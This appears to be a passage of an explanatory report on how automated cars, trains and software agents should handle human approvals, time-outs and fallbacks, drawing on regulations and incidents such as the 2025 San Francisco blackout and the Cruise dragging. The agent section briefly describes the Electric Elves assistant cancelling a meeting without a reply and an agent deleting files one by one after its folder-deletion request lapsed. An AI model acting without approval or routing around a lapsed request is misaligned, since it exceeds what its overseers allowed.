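If a driver takes both hands off the wheel, the car also issues a request after 5 s, but it may wait up to 5 s longer if the driver is still watching the road.

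If the driver of this car looks away in the motorway scene just as the closure comes into range, the car reaches the closure one second after the second warning. The sequence therefore can't replace collision avoidance, and the regulation requires these cars to have automatic emergency braking as well. The warnings are meant to shorten the driver's response time before anything happens, because a driver who is already looking ahead doesn't first have to find the danger.

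### The rules that governments voted on in 2026

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a regulation for fully automated driving, draft No. 185. In early December 2026 it is still a draft, and it can become law at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation becomes law on adoption unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that it would probably enter into force in about a month.

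The draft relies less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does and more on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after the cars are on sale, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Its vocabulary also differs. One set of late corrections, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which describes a result instead of a manoeuvre. Proposed guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the rules specify when a car must reach such a condition but not how. A manufacturer that has to defend its own timing will need something like the calculation above.

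In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for the hand-over, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the committee's papers. If the time available for the transition ran out and the user wasn't suitably engaged, the car would have to abandon the hand-over and go to its fallback. If there was too little time from the start, it would go straight to the fallback.

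That second proposal would write the "do not ask" branch of the procedure into law. The group also wants to establish that an early notice to get ready doesn't start the hand-over, so a car could warn its driver well before the closure without starting the countdown.

Regulations 157 and 171 were up for amendment at the June session, according to a list from the Council of the EU. The forum adopted roughly 90 amendments, which UN News describes as clarifications for vehicles with automated driving, so they probably did not change the timers.

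### Four seconds for the train driver

Railways reached a neater solution, partly because a train can't swerve. In the European Train Control System, the signalling standard that is replacing Europe's national systems, the onboard computer receives the distance to the point where the train must stop. From this it calculates a braking curve, which gives the highest speed at each point on the track from which the train can still stop in time.

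The computer applies the brakes if the train is about to exceed what that curve allows. The driver sees a lower limit, the permitted speed, set so that a train that exceeds it has 4 s before the brakes intervene. A warning sounds 2 s before they do. The response time is therefore a strip of track in front of the braking distance, and its length depends on speed. For a train that brakes at 0.7 m/s², an illustrative figure:

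| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 550 m | 111 m |
| 160 km/h | 1,410 m | 178 m |
| 300 km/h | 4,960 m | 333 m |

The time allowed for the driver to respond adds only 7% to the braking distance at 300 km/h, compared with 20% at 100 km/h. But each extra second means trains must run further apart, so a busy line carries fewer of them.

Four seconds would be enough for 78% of car drivers in the illustrative distribution. Train drivers should do better, since they are trained and their display announces the coming restriction earlier. Slow responses also matter less, because the train then brakes by itself.

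The train driver can answer the warning just by braking. If the driver brakes early enough to keep the train under the permitted speed, the computer doesn't intervene. A car can treat its driver's braking in the same way, but only if the braking is strong enough to avoid the collision, because a light touch on the pedal shows only that the driver is alert.

### What silence should mean

Regulation 171 requires the driver's approval for some manoeuvres and gives the driver a veto over others. If the car proposes a lane change as a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, it must stay in its lane if the driver doesn't reply. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car notifies the driver, at least 3 s ahead where possible, and then goes ahead unless the driver stops it.

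Only 58% of the drivers in the illustrative distribution would respond within 3 s, so the notice makes sense only for a driver who is already watching. Under the regulation, the car may not start any manoeuvre while it is warning the driver about inattention, so not responding in effect counts as consent only if the driver could have objected.

The motorway car could use both rules at once. Moving into the next lane may be the better way past the closure, but a mistake could put the car in front of a lorry, so it should change lanes only if an attentive driver agrees. Braking to a stop before the closure is unpleasant but safe to do without permission, so the car should do it at the time-out unless the driver has taken over.

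A single default for the whole car would do worse, because an unresponsive driver would hit the closure if every action needed approval and would be carried into traffic if every action went ahead by default.

### Late and stale answers

An answer can arrive before the time-out and still be out of date when the system acts on it. Suppose the driver approves the lane change while a car in the next lane is 80 m behind, doing 130 km/h and closing at 8.3 m/s. Regulation 171 allows the manoeuvre only if the driver behind wouldn't have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to stay at least one second's travel away. If that driver starts to brake 0.4 s after the lane change begins, the gap has to be at least 43 m. It shrinks to that in 4.5 s, after which the car can no longer use the approval.

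The regulation therefore requires the car to check, after the driver confirms a lane change, that the conditions under which the driver approved it still hold. The car may not begin the manoeuvre if something obstructs the path or if the reason for the manoeuvre no longer exists.

Answers that arrive after the time-out need a different rule. Once the motorway car has started its stop, a late "yes, change lanes" shouldn't cancel it, because the case for changing lanes assumed more road and a higher speed. The driver can still take the wheel, which returns control to a person with a current view of the road.

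When a car asks a remote helper for advice, it has to apply the time-out to the moment the answer arrives. Suppose the time-out is 5.0 s and the link has a delay of 0.25 s, Waymo's average for its helpers abroad. If the helper presses the button 4.9 s after the car sent its question, the answer arrives after 5.15 s, which is too late. The car should reject it and tell the helper, who will otherwise believe that the car is following the advice. Every answer also needs the number of the question it belongs to. Otherwise a slow "go ahead" about a traffic cone could reach the car after it has moved on to a question about a pedestrian.

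A single component has to decide what happens when a person's answer and the time-out nearly coincide. If the planner checks for a reply while a separate timer starts the brakes, the planner can accept the reply within a few milliseconds of the timer expiring, and the car may begin a lane change under full braking. A simple rule is to give the time-out priority whenever the two nearly coincide, and to let only a physical override cancel the braking.

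### Overriding a manoeuvre under way

Drivers often respond by taking the wheel or pressing a pedal at the same moment as the machine acts. Braking is the easy case, because under both regulations a driver who brakes harder than the car overrides it.

The driver and the system can give conflicting steering inputs. Regulation 171 gives the driver priority at all times and limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 N, about what it takes to lift a 5 kg weight. The regulation therefore allows only soft protection, which the driver can override. This suits a driver who is supposed to be watching the road and remains responsible for the car.

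Regulation 157 covers drivers who may have been reading, and it gives the automated system more power to resist their input. Steering overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which varies with signs of attention such as whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. Someone who grabs the wheel while looking at a phone may therefore not get control. If an input would itself create an imminent collision risk, the system may reduce its effect or suppress it entirely, which is a form of hard protection. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching itself off until the danger has passed.

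An automated system should not resist a person's input merely because the system would have acted differently. Inagaki and Sheridan sort human actions into those that are required, merely allowed or inappropriate in the situation. The third kind gives the computer a reason to block an input. A driver who steers round an obstacle when the car had planned to brake is taking an allowed action, provided that the next lane is free.

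A system also needs a rule for when an override ends. Under Regulation 171, speed control resumes by itself after the driver presses the accelerator, but if the driver brakes harder than the system, it resumes only when the driver asks for it. This difference is sensible because a driver who brakes may have seen a danger that the system missed, and speeding up again a second later would cancel the correction. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX cancelled pilots' corrections in much the same way.

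### Handing control back

The evidence on take-overs showed that the first touch of the wheel is a poor sign of regained control. Under Regulation 157, the car may therefore switch off automated driving during a take-over request when it detects that the driver has taken hold of the wheel, but only if it also confirms that the driver is attentive. The off button has a similar safeguard, so that drivers can't use it with both hands off the wheel.

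After the switch-off, the car must not drop into a lesser form of assistance that keeps steering or holding its speed, because a driver could easily mistake that for the full system. The car is allowed to reduce its steering support gradually, and emergency braking stays on.

The October proposals would put a similar fade in draft 185. The car would reduce its own control as the user takes over, and increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. The user would also have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately. Wang and Zhou found that the time to collision usually kept falling in the seconds after a hand-over, so the fade would help then. But a driver who feels the car take the wheel back may not know who is steering.

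The rules are stricter after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The system switches off when the car has stopped, the hazard lights stay on, and the car may not move again until someone drives it. The driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the engine. If the car could set off again by itself, it might repeat the whole sequence with the driver still asleep.

### Software agents with nobody at the desk

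AI agents that move money, edit files or change databases also wait for people. Usually no collision is imminent, so the designer can't set the time-out by working back from a last safe moment.

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a draft on how banks could document what their agents may do, sort agents into five tiers by what they do alone and by who steps in when they can't continue. The three upper tiers match the rules above:

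| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T2 | A person approves every material action and sees exactly which resource it will affect | A loan agent pauses before each change to the bank's records |
| T3 | The agent handles the task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | A trading monitor closes minor alerts and passes on the serious ones |
| T4 | Nobody approves in advance, software blocks anything out of bounds, and a person hears afterwards | A card system accepts or declines payments within milliseconds |

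Of T3 they write that "the handoff is where the risk resides", which applies equally to the motorway car.

For T2 and T3, the waiting rule from earlier means that if a loan application can sit overnight at almost no loss, the agent should let it. Acting without a reply gains a few hours and risks a wrong entry in the bank's records, so the safe default at the time-out is to leave everything as it was, withdraw the request and report that it lapsed. The Electric Elves assistant instead acted without a reply when it cancelled the research meeting.

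The agent still needs a time-out, because office approvals can also become outdated. If a manager approves a payment on Monday and the supplier's bank details change on Wednesday, the manager may not know. An approval should therefore cover one exact action on one version of the data, and lapse when either changes. Hsu and colleagues' certificates of an agent's reliability similarly expire on a set date or after a material change, such as a new model or wider access rights, whichever comes first.

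Doing nothing can sometimes cause harm. A cloud job may run up a huge bill over a weekend, or a security certificate may expire at midnight. A person can authorise a narrow response in advance, such as pausing the job or renewing the certificate on the same terms. If nobody has, the agent should prefer a step that someone can undo later. For example, it should hold a suspicious transfer until morning rather than send it, because a completed transfer is usually hard to reverse.

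If a request times out, the agent should also treat this as a refusal of permission to bring about the same outcome by any other method. For example, if its request to delete a folder lapses, it should not then delete the files one by one.

Frequent requests create the opposite problem, where people approve everything. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank's claim about an agent's tier fails if its approval logs show people approving requests reflexively. Response times in those logs are useful evidence, since someone who approves a long database change within two seconds can't have read it.

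Banks mostly have to set these limits for themselves. Hsu and colleagues note that no published standard specifies how to state what a deployed agent may do and how independently it may act. The US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk does not cover AI agents.

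## Choosing what happens when nobody answers in time

When the time-out expires, the machine carries out its fallback. A road vehicle has five main options:

| Fallback | Main risk | Can the vehicle undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in its lane | Traffic behind runs into it | Yes, by driving on |
| Pull over | It hits someone it has not detected | Partly, because it has to merge again |
| Stay where it has stopped | It blocks other traffic, including ambulances | Yes, at any moment |
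| Continue slowly | It drives into the hazard it was unsure about | Not after a collision |
| Turn back | It meets traffic while turning, or runs short of fuel or charge | Usually, with a loss of time |

The last column matters because a machine falls back when it is unsure, so some of its fallbacks will be mistakes. A car that stops for a shadow can drive on a few seconds later. Stopping somewhere safe also removes the deadline, so a person can take ten minutes to answer a question that had to be answered in five seconds while the car was moving.

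In the town scene, braking in the lane is the natural choice, since the car needs only 12.1 m and drivers in towns expect others to stop. The motorway car would do better to move onto the hard shoulder. Moving 3.5 m sideways, with a comfortable sideways acceleration and then deceleration of 1 m/s², takes about 3.7 s, or 104 m of road at 100 km/h. After waiting the full 5.0 s, the car has only 97 m left, so it has to brake while it moves over. Braking at 4 m/s² reduces the distance it needs to about 76 m. If the roadworks have closed the shoulder too, the car has to stop in its lane.

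### Where stopping is dangerous

A driver on a motorway at 100 km/h who takes 2.7 s to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 123 m to stop. If the driver comes round a bend and first sees a stopped car from 100 m away, they hit it at about 70 km/h. The danger lasts as long as the car stands there, and in a lane that carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, about 17 drivers a minute have to notice and avoid it. The danger is slightly smaller for the motorway car, because drivers behind it have to leave the closed lane anyway.

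Operators of driverless vehicles therefore plan for the vehicle to leave the lane. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo described a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h), with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training.

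None of this helps if the car doesn't recognise the closure. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101.

At a railway crossing, stopping can be the worst choice. A train at 100 km/h that brakes at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 m to stop, so its driver often can't stop for a car on the track. A car that has to move 15 m to get clear can do so in about 5 s at 10 km/h. If nobody answers in time, the car should therefore keep going until it is off the rails, and it should not enter the crossing unless there is room on the far side. The same applies to junctions, where a stationary car blocks traffic in two directions.

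An aeroplane can't stop in flight, but it can circle, follow a route agreed in advance, return or land, all of which use fuel. A small drone can hover, but only while its battery lasts. With 20 minutes of charge, a 12-minute flight home and 3 minutes in reserve, it can wait 5 minutes for an answer before it has to turn back.

People also disagree about what counts as a safe stop. The engineering standard for automated driving calls the end state a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants to add a minimum requirement to that definition, so that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't would not have reached a minimal risk condition. Smith says such a car arguably belongs at level 3 of the standard's scale, where the system relies on a person to take over, and not at level 4, where the car has to reach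 safety alone.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but sometimes they also ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars "wait until their requests are addressed". This approval rule has no time-out, the same flaw that led the first Electric Elves assistants to leave colleagues sitting in a meeting room.

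The afternoon went like this, according to Waymo's filing, the city's reply in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026):

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope well for several hours |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
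| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about Waymo cars |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

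During the outage, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without help. In more than 96% of these the car later drove on by itself, so people had to fetch or move a car in at most 64 cases. The total overstates the effect on traffic, since Waymo says it includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city counted 42 incidents between 14:00 and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday, but its count is certainly too low because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

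Waymo's hotline for emergency services, which was meant to solve such problems, also jammed. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The line had already failed once, in June 2025, when five calls totalling 38 minutes brought no effective response.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to a loss of the mobile connection, while Waymo blames a surge of requests that its agents could not answer fast enough. Waymo's explanation fits the evidence better, because its cars had crossed dark traffic signals for hours before the trouble began, and nearly all the stopped ones later drove on. Some cars may still have lost their connection.

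#### What Waymo changed

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, when it had fewer cars. After the blackout, Waymo added an alert for staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask less often.

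Marking the region helps the car judge whether a signal is really dark. Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, and that the software mistakes one lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one. When the software reports a dark signal, it is right only about half the time, so asking a person makes sense. If 80% of the signals in a region are dark, the same report is wrong about once in 4,000 times, and the car can treat the junction as a four-way stop without asking.

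Both changes deal with blackouts, and neither limits how long a car will wait if some other event makes hundreds of cars send requests at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were again part of a traffic jam on 4 July 2026, this time around the city's holiday celebrations, and that the mayor asked for statewide standards. In November several more stalled in flooded streets, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). It isn't clear that queues of requests played a part in either case.

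### How a queue of requests grows

If each request occupies a remote agent for 30 seconds, one agent can handle two requests a minute, and the roughly 70 agents Waymo has on duty can handle about 140.

As long as fewer requests than that arrive, the queue stays short, but the wait rises steeply near the limit. The following figures come from a standard formula for telephone exchanges, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take longer than others:

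| Requests per minute | Average wait before an agent is free |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0.4 s |
| 130 | 2.6 s |
| 138 | 26 s |
| 140 or more | Keeps growing |

A 15% increase, from 120 to 138, makes the wait about sixty times as long. A company that watches only its average response time would see almost nothing wrong until shortly before the system fails.

Above the limit, the calculation is simpler. If λ requests arrive per minute and agents clear μ, the backlog after t minutes is (λ − μ)t, and a request made at that moment waits

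(λ − μ)t / μ.

At 300 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 160 every minute. After ten minutes it holds 1,600 requests, and a new one waits 1,600/140, or about eleven minutes. If requests then fall to 100 a minute, agents can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so they need another 40 minutes to clear it.

At one open request per car, San Francisco's 829 cars could not have produced a backlog of 1,600, and the longest wait would have been about six minutes. Some stops evidently lasted far longer, perhaps because requests took more than 30 s in chaotic traffic or because fewer than 70 agents could help. The agents serve several cities, and Waymo certifies them for particular kinds of request. Cars that got an answer could also have rejoined the queue at the next junction. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, about eight per car.

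Smith suspects that the industry's poor queue management is another cause. Robotaxis in San Francisco blocked other robotaxis, so answering a car at the back achieved nothing until someone had freed the car in front. Simulations by Wang and colleagues lend some support to this view, because the best order for answering questions depended on the whole queue.

### A time-out that holds when every car asks

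On an ordinary day, requests from different cars are nearly independent. If one request in a hundred goes unanswered within 10 s, a fleet of 829 cars that each ask once will have about eight time-outs. A blackout, a flood or a failed data centre affects many cars at once, and hundreds time out within the same few minutes. So the designer can't treat the fallback as a rare event that somebody will sort out later.

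The time-out is easy to guarantee, because a timer on board the car doesn't depend on the length of the queue. But the fallback must also work without a person. A car that pulls over and then needs an agent's permission to leave still has to queue for a person. There must also be room for all the cars to fall back at once. If each takes up 6 m of kerb, 829 cars need about 5 km of free parking, which a busy city centre doesn't have just before Christmas. Some should therefore keep driving, cautiously, out of the affected area.

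Cars also have to withdraw requests that have timed out. If they don't, and the agents work through the list in order, then after ten minutes at 300 requests a minute the agents would be answering only expired requests. With those requests withdrawn, the agents can spend all their time on live ones and answer 140 of every 300, or 47%, in time. The other 53% of cars use their fallback.

An operator can also reduce the number of cars that might ask for help. The robotaxi company Zoox told Senator Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and will take cars out of service, call in more agents or move requests to another centre. If each car in a blackout asked once every five minutes, 140 answers a minute would be enough for 700 cars. Waymo had 829 in the area, so on these assumptions it would have had to withdraw about 130 to keep the queue from growing.

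New California rules require driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can order driverless cars out of an emergency zone, and the fleet then has two minutes to leave, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. A car that waits for an agent without a time-out may miss the two-minute limit.

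### Austin, 12 January 2026

A time-out helps when nobody answers, but a person can also answer promptly and be wrong. In Austin, Texas, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

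The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account, and the board has not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved off. Nobody was hurt. The agent was in Michigan, not at one of Waymo's centres in the Philippines, so a long-distance link is an unlikely explanation.

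The car was already in the right fallback state, stopped and waiting for the agent's reply. The reply led it to leave that safe state for a dangerous one. If the agent had never replied and the car had stayed stopped until the bus withdrew its stop arms, it would have obeyed the law and lost perhaps a minute.

Operators say their cars reject unsafe advice, which is plausible for some kinds of advice. If an agent suggests a path round a parked lorry, the car can check the path for cyclists with its own sensors. But this car requested help because its software couldn't determine whether the bus was loading, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

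One remedy is to ask a second agent when a wrong answer would release the car into serious danger. If each agent misjudges one such scene in 200 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in one scene in 40,000. The errors won't be fully independent, since both agents see the same pictures. Asking two agents also doubles the agent time each question takes, so a designer should reserve it for questions like this one rather than use it for dark traffic lights in a blackout.

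Austin's school district had reported several similar incidents since the school year began. The January incident came after Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and notes that Waymo refused the district's request to stop driving while school buses were running. Withdrawing the cars for a few hours a day would have been a fallback for the whole fleet.

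### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Pulling over is the standard advice after a crash, but it can cause harm, as it did with a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. The robotaxi stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, Fortune (2024) reported. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and she was severely injured.

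Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put after every collision. According to recall documents published by NHTSA, the choice depended on factors including which road users were involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on such information just after a crash, when it is least trustworthy. For example, someone lying under the front of a car is out of view of most of its sensors.

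Cruise had a safe alternative because the car was already stationary, though staying there would have delayed traffic. A veto rule would not have helped. If the car accelerated steadily, it covered the 6 m in about 3.5 s, and a remote agent could hardly have understood the scene and objected in that time. An approval rule would have kept the car still until someone had looked through its cameras or gone to the scene.

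Cruise paused its driverless fleet in October 2023. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. After regulators revoked its permit, the company eventually stopped operating, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

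Many automated cars are still designed to pull over after a collision. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars do so whether or not a person has confirmed the collision. On a motorway this may well be right, because a second crash is likely. On a city street it is safe only if the car can rule out that anyone is underneath or beside it. Otherwise, the car should stay where it is.

Staying put was right after the Cruise collision and would have been right in Austin, but during the blackout it blocked ambulances. A fallback therefore has to depend on where the vehicle is and what has just happened to it.

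### An extra check or a hidden dependence

Operators describe remote help as an extra check. Waymo told the senator that its cars may ask for help even when they could proceed confidently, and that in the vast majority of cases the car resolves the question itself before an agent replies. On average, its agents answer in "a matter of seconds". Motional's cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection, and Nuro's go to a safe state. Aurora designs its trucks so that their safety should not be affected if no specialist ever responds.

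Critics argue that these cars depend on people. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey says that a car which has to stop when it can't reach a person in time is relying on that person, and points out that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules for remote operations, including a backup for catastrophic failures. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Koopman calls the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the driving software.

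The engineering professor Billy Riggs draws the opposite conclusion. He told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer, and that they could have pulled over in the blackout without any mobile service.

The two descriptions fit different parts of the task. Braking for a pedestrian doesn't involve an agent, so a Waymo car probably doesn't depend on one to avoid collisions. But on the night of the blackout, many cars did not start moving again without a reply, and perhaps could not. If a car waits indefinitely for an agent's check, it can't proceed when nobody is free to perform it, so it depends on the agent for that part of the task.

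The number of requests alone wouldn't settle the argument because, as Waymo rightly says, it includes many questions that the car goes on to answer itself. It would be more useful to know how often, and for how long, cars stand still in traffic until a person replies. Waymo released its count of long stops during the blackout but claims confidentiality for its regular reports. San Francisco has asked the regulator to make such data public.

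## Testing whether the timing is safe

The time-outs in both scenes depend on a 0.5 s allowance for delays, an illustrative curve of response times and assumed braking rates. A reviewer at a regulator or inside the company can check these figures with five tests. The order matters because latency determines how much time is left for a person, and response times determine whether asking one makes sense. The other three tests are attempts to make the resulting time-out fail.

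| Test | What to demand | A pass for the motorway car |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The delay from sensor to brakes at full computing load, including the slowest cases | Stays within the 0.5 s allowance |
| Response time | The first response of typical users who don't expect an alert | 95% respond before the car has to brake |
| Silent, late and wrong answers | Trials in which the person fails in each of these ways | Stops before the closure every time |
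| Failed link and mass requests | Trials without a connection, and with the whole fleet asking at once | Starts its fallback on time without outside help |
| Nuisance interventions | A count of needless braking and needless requests | Stays below a rate fixed before the test |

### Running the tests

The reviewer should measure latency on the car's own computer, on a crowded street and after hours of driving. Averages hide slow cases, and so can high percentiles. The planner described earlier is slow once in a hundred cycles, so its 95th-percentile latency still looks low. The reviewer needs the slowest measurements and the scenes that produced them.

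Response times are harder to measure because people in an experiment about take-over requests expect one. Zhang and colleagues found that people respond about a second faster the second time, so each participant gives only one realistic measurement. Participants should resemble the car's buyers rather than its engineers. Before the request, they should have ridden long enough to lose interest in the road, with a phone in hand if the rules allow it.

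United Nations Regulation 157 already requires a check that the car starts its minimal risk manoeuvre when the driver does not answer a transition demand. To test late answers, the tester should send replies a few milliseconds before and after the time-out, because a conflict between the planner and the timer may appear only then. To test wrong answers, a test driver can steer towards an occupied lane, or a helper can tell the car that a loading school bus is not loading.

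Testers should cut the link before the request leaves, while the helper is looking at it, and after the helper has replied. They should also make every car in the fleet request help at the same moment. Regulation 157 requires authorities to simulate a fault in at least one unit, but it doesn't require them to test several failures together, which a blackout can cause.

The last check is a count of nuisance interventions, because a system that brakes for everything could pass all the other checks. Regulation 157 includes a track test in which the car may not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. A few track runs will catch only gross errors, so the reviewer also needs counts from ordinary roads, collected with the same software version as the other tests.

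### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below 3/n. A record of 3,000 clean trials supports a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, and nothing stronger.

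| Claim | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| 95% of drivers respond in time | 60 drivers |
| 99% of drivers respond in time | 300 drivers |
| The fallback fails at most once in 1,000 uses | 3,000 trials |
| False hard braking happens at most once in 100,000 km | 300,000 km |
| Fewer deaths than with US drivers, at roughly one per 130 million km | About 400 million km |

The test in the first row would be hard for the motorway car to pass. If 89% of drivers respond within its 5.0 s, as in the illustrative distribution, the chance that all 60 drivers in a test do so is about one in a thousand.

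A record with failures still supports a claim, but a weaker one. With one failure, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and with two to 6.3/n, so 3,000 trials with one failure support a bound of only about one failure in 630 trials. Repeating the test until a batch has no failures proves nothing. Engineers who fix the fault have to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested the old software.

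The weakest assumption in this kind of test is that the trials are independent. A computer running ten cycles a second completes 3,000 in five minutes, but they all share the same street, weather and processor temperature, so they may be little more useful than a single trial for finding rare delays. Making 3,000 runs at one mannequin on one track has the same problem. The trials have to differ in the ways that could cause a failure, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

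### The careful driver of Regulation 157

No car can avoid every collision, so a test also needs a rule for which ones count against the car. For situations its fixed rules don't cover, Regulation 157 requires the car to do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Its third annex offers two mathematical models of that driver as guidance. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, the models are meant to separate preventable scenarios from unpreventable ones.

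In a cut-in, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. In the simpler model, the driver ignores the other car until it has drifted more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver then needs 0.4 s to recognise the risk and 0.75 s to start braking. Braking builds up over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

The build-up costs about half its length, 0.3 s, so the total delay is 0.4 + 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.45 s. If the driver closes in on the other car at speed w, the gap needed when the drift passes 0.375 m is

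gap = 1.45w + w²/(2 × 7.6).

For the motorway car at 100 km/h, the middle column gives the gap below which the model driver hits the other car. The last column gives the same threshold for an automated car with the 0.5 s allowance and 8 m/s² of braking.

| Speed of the car cutting in | Gap the model driver needs | Gap the automated car needs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 km/h | 10 m | 5 m |
| 60 km/h | 24 m | 13 m |
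| 40 km/h | 42 m | 26 m |
| 20 km/h | 65 m | 42 m |

If a car at 60 km/h cuts in 20 m ahead, the model driver hits it at a closing speed of almost 30 km/h, so the scenario counts as unpreventable. The automated car would have matched its speed with several metres to spare. A manufacturer that treated the model driver as the only standard could therefore sell a car that has avoidable crashes. To prevent this, the regulation also requires the car to avoid any collision it safely can, and notes that automated systems may prevent some "unpreventable" cases.

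It also has a fixed rule for a cut-in at steady speed. The car must avoid the collision if, when the other car's tyre is 0.3 m over the line, the time to collision is more than w/12 + 0.35 s and the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, that time is 1.3 s. The model driver would need about 1.4 s at the same point if the other car, 1.8 m wide in a 3.5 m lane, moves sideways at 1 m/s, and 1.7 s at 1.5 m/s. The fixed rule is therefore stricter than the model driver, especially for fast cut-ins.

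*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of AI driving models on hazards that suddenly appear in their path, does not use a model driver. It marks a case as unavoidable only if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² could have prevented an at-fault collision. Such cases occurred only at the shortest look-ahead, 0.5 s, where they made up 22% of the samples in one data set and 28% in the other. By that standard, which allows no time for latency, a gap of about 8 m would be enough for the 60 km/h cut-in. The standard is too strict for approving a car but useful for comparing software.

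### Running the model drivers through real near-crashes

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested whether the regulation's driver models are competent and careful. The researchers took 38 cut-ins from a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on public roads. In each, a real driver had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. They rebuilt the events in a simulator, removed the driver's braking and let each model respond instead. Without any response, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

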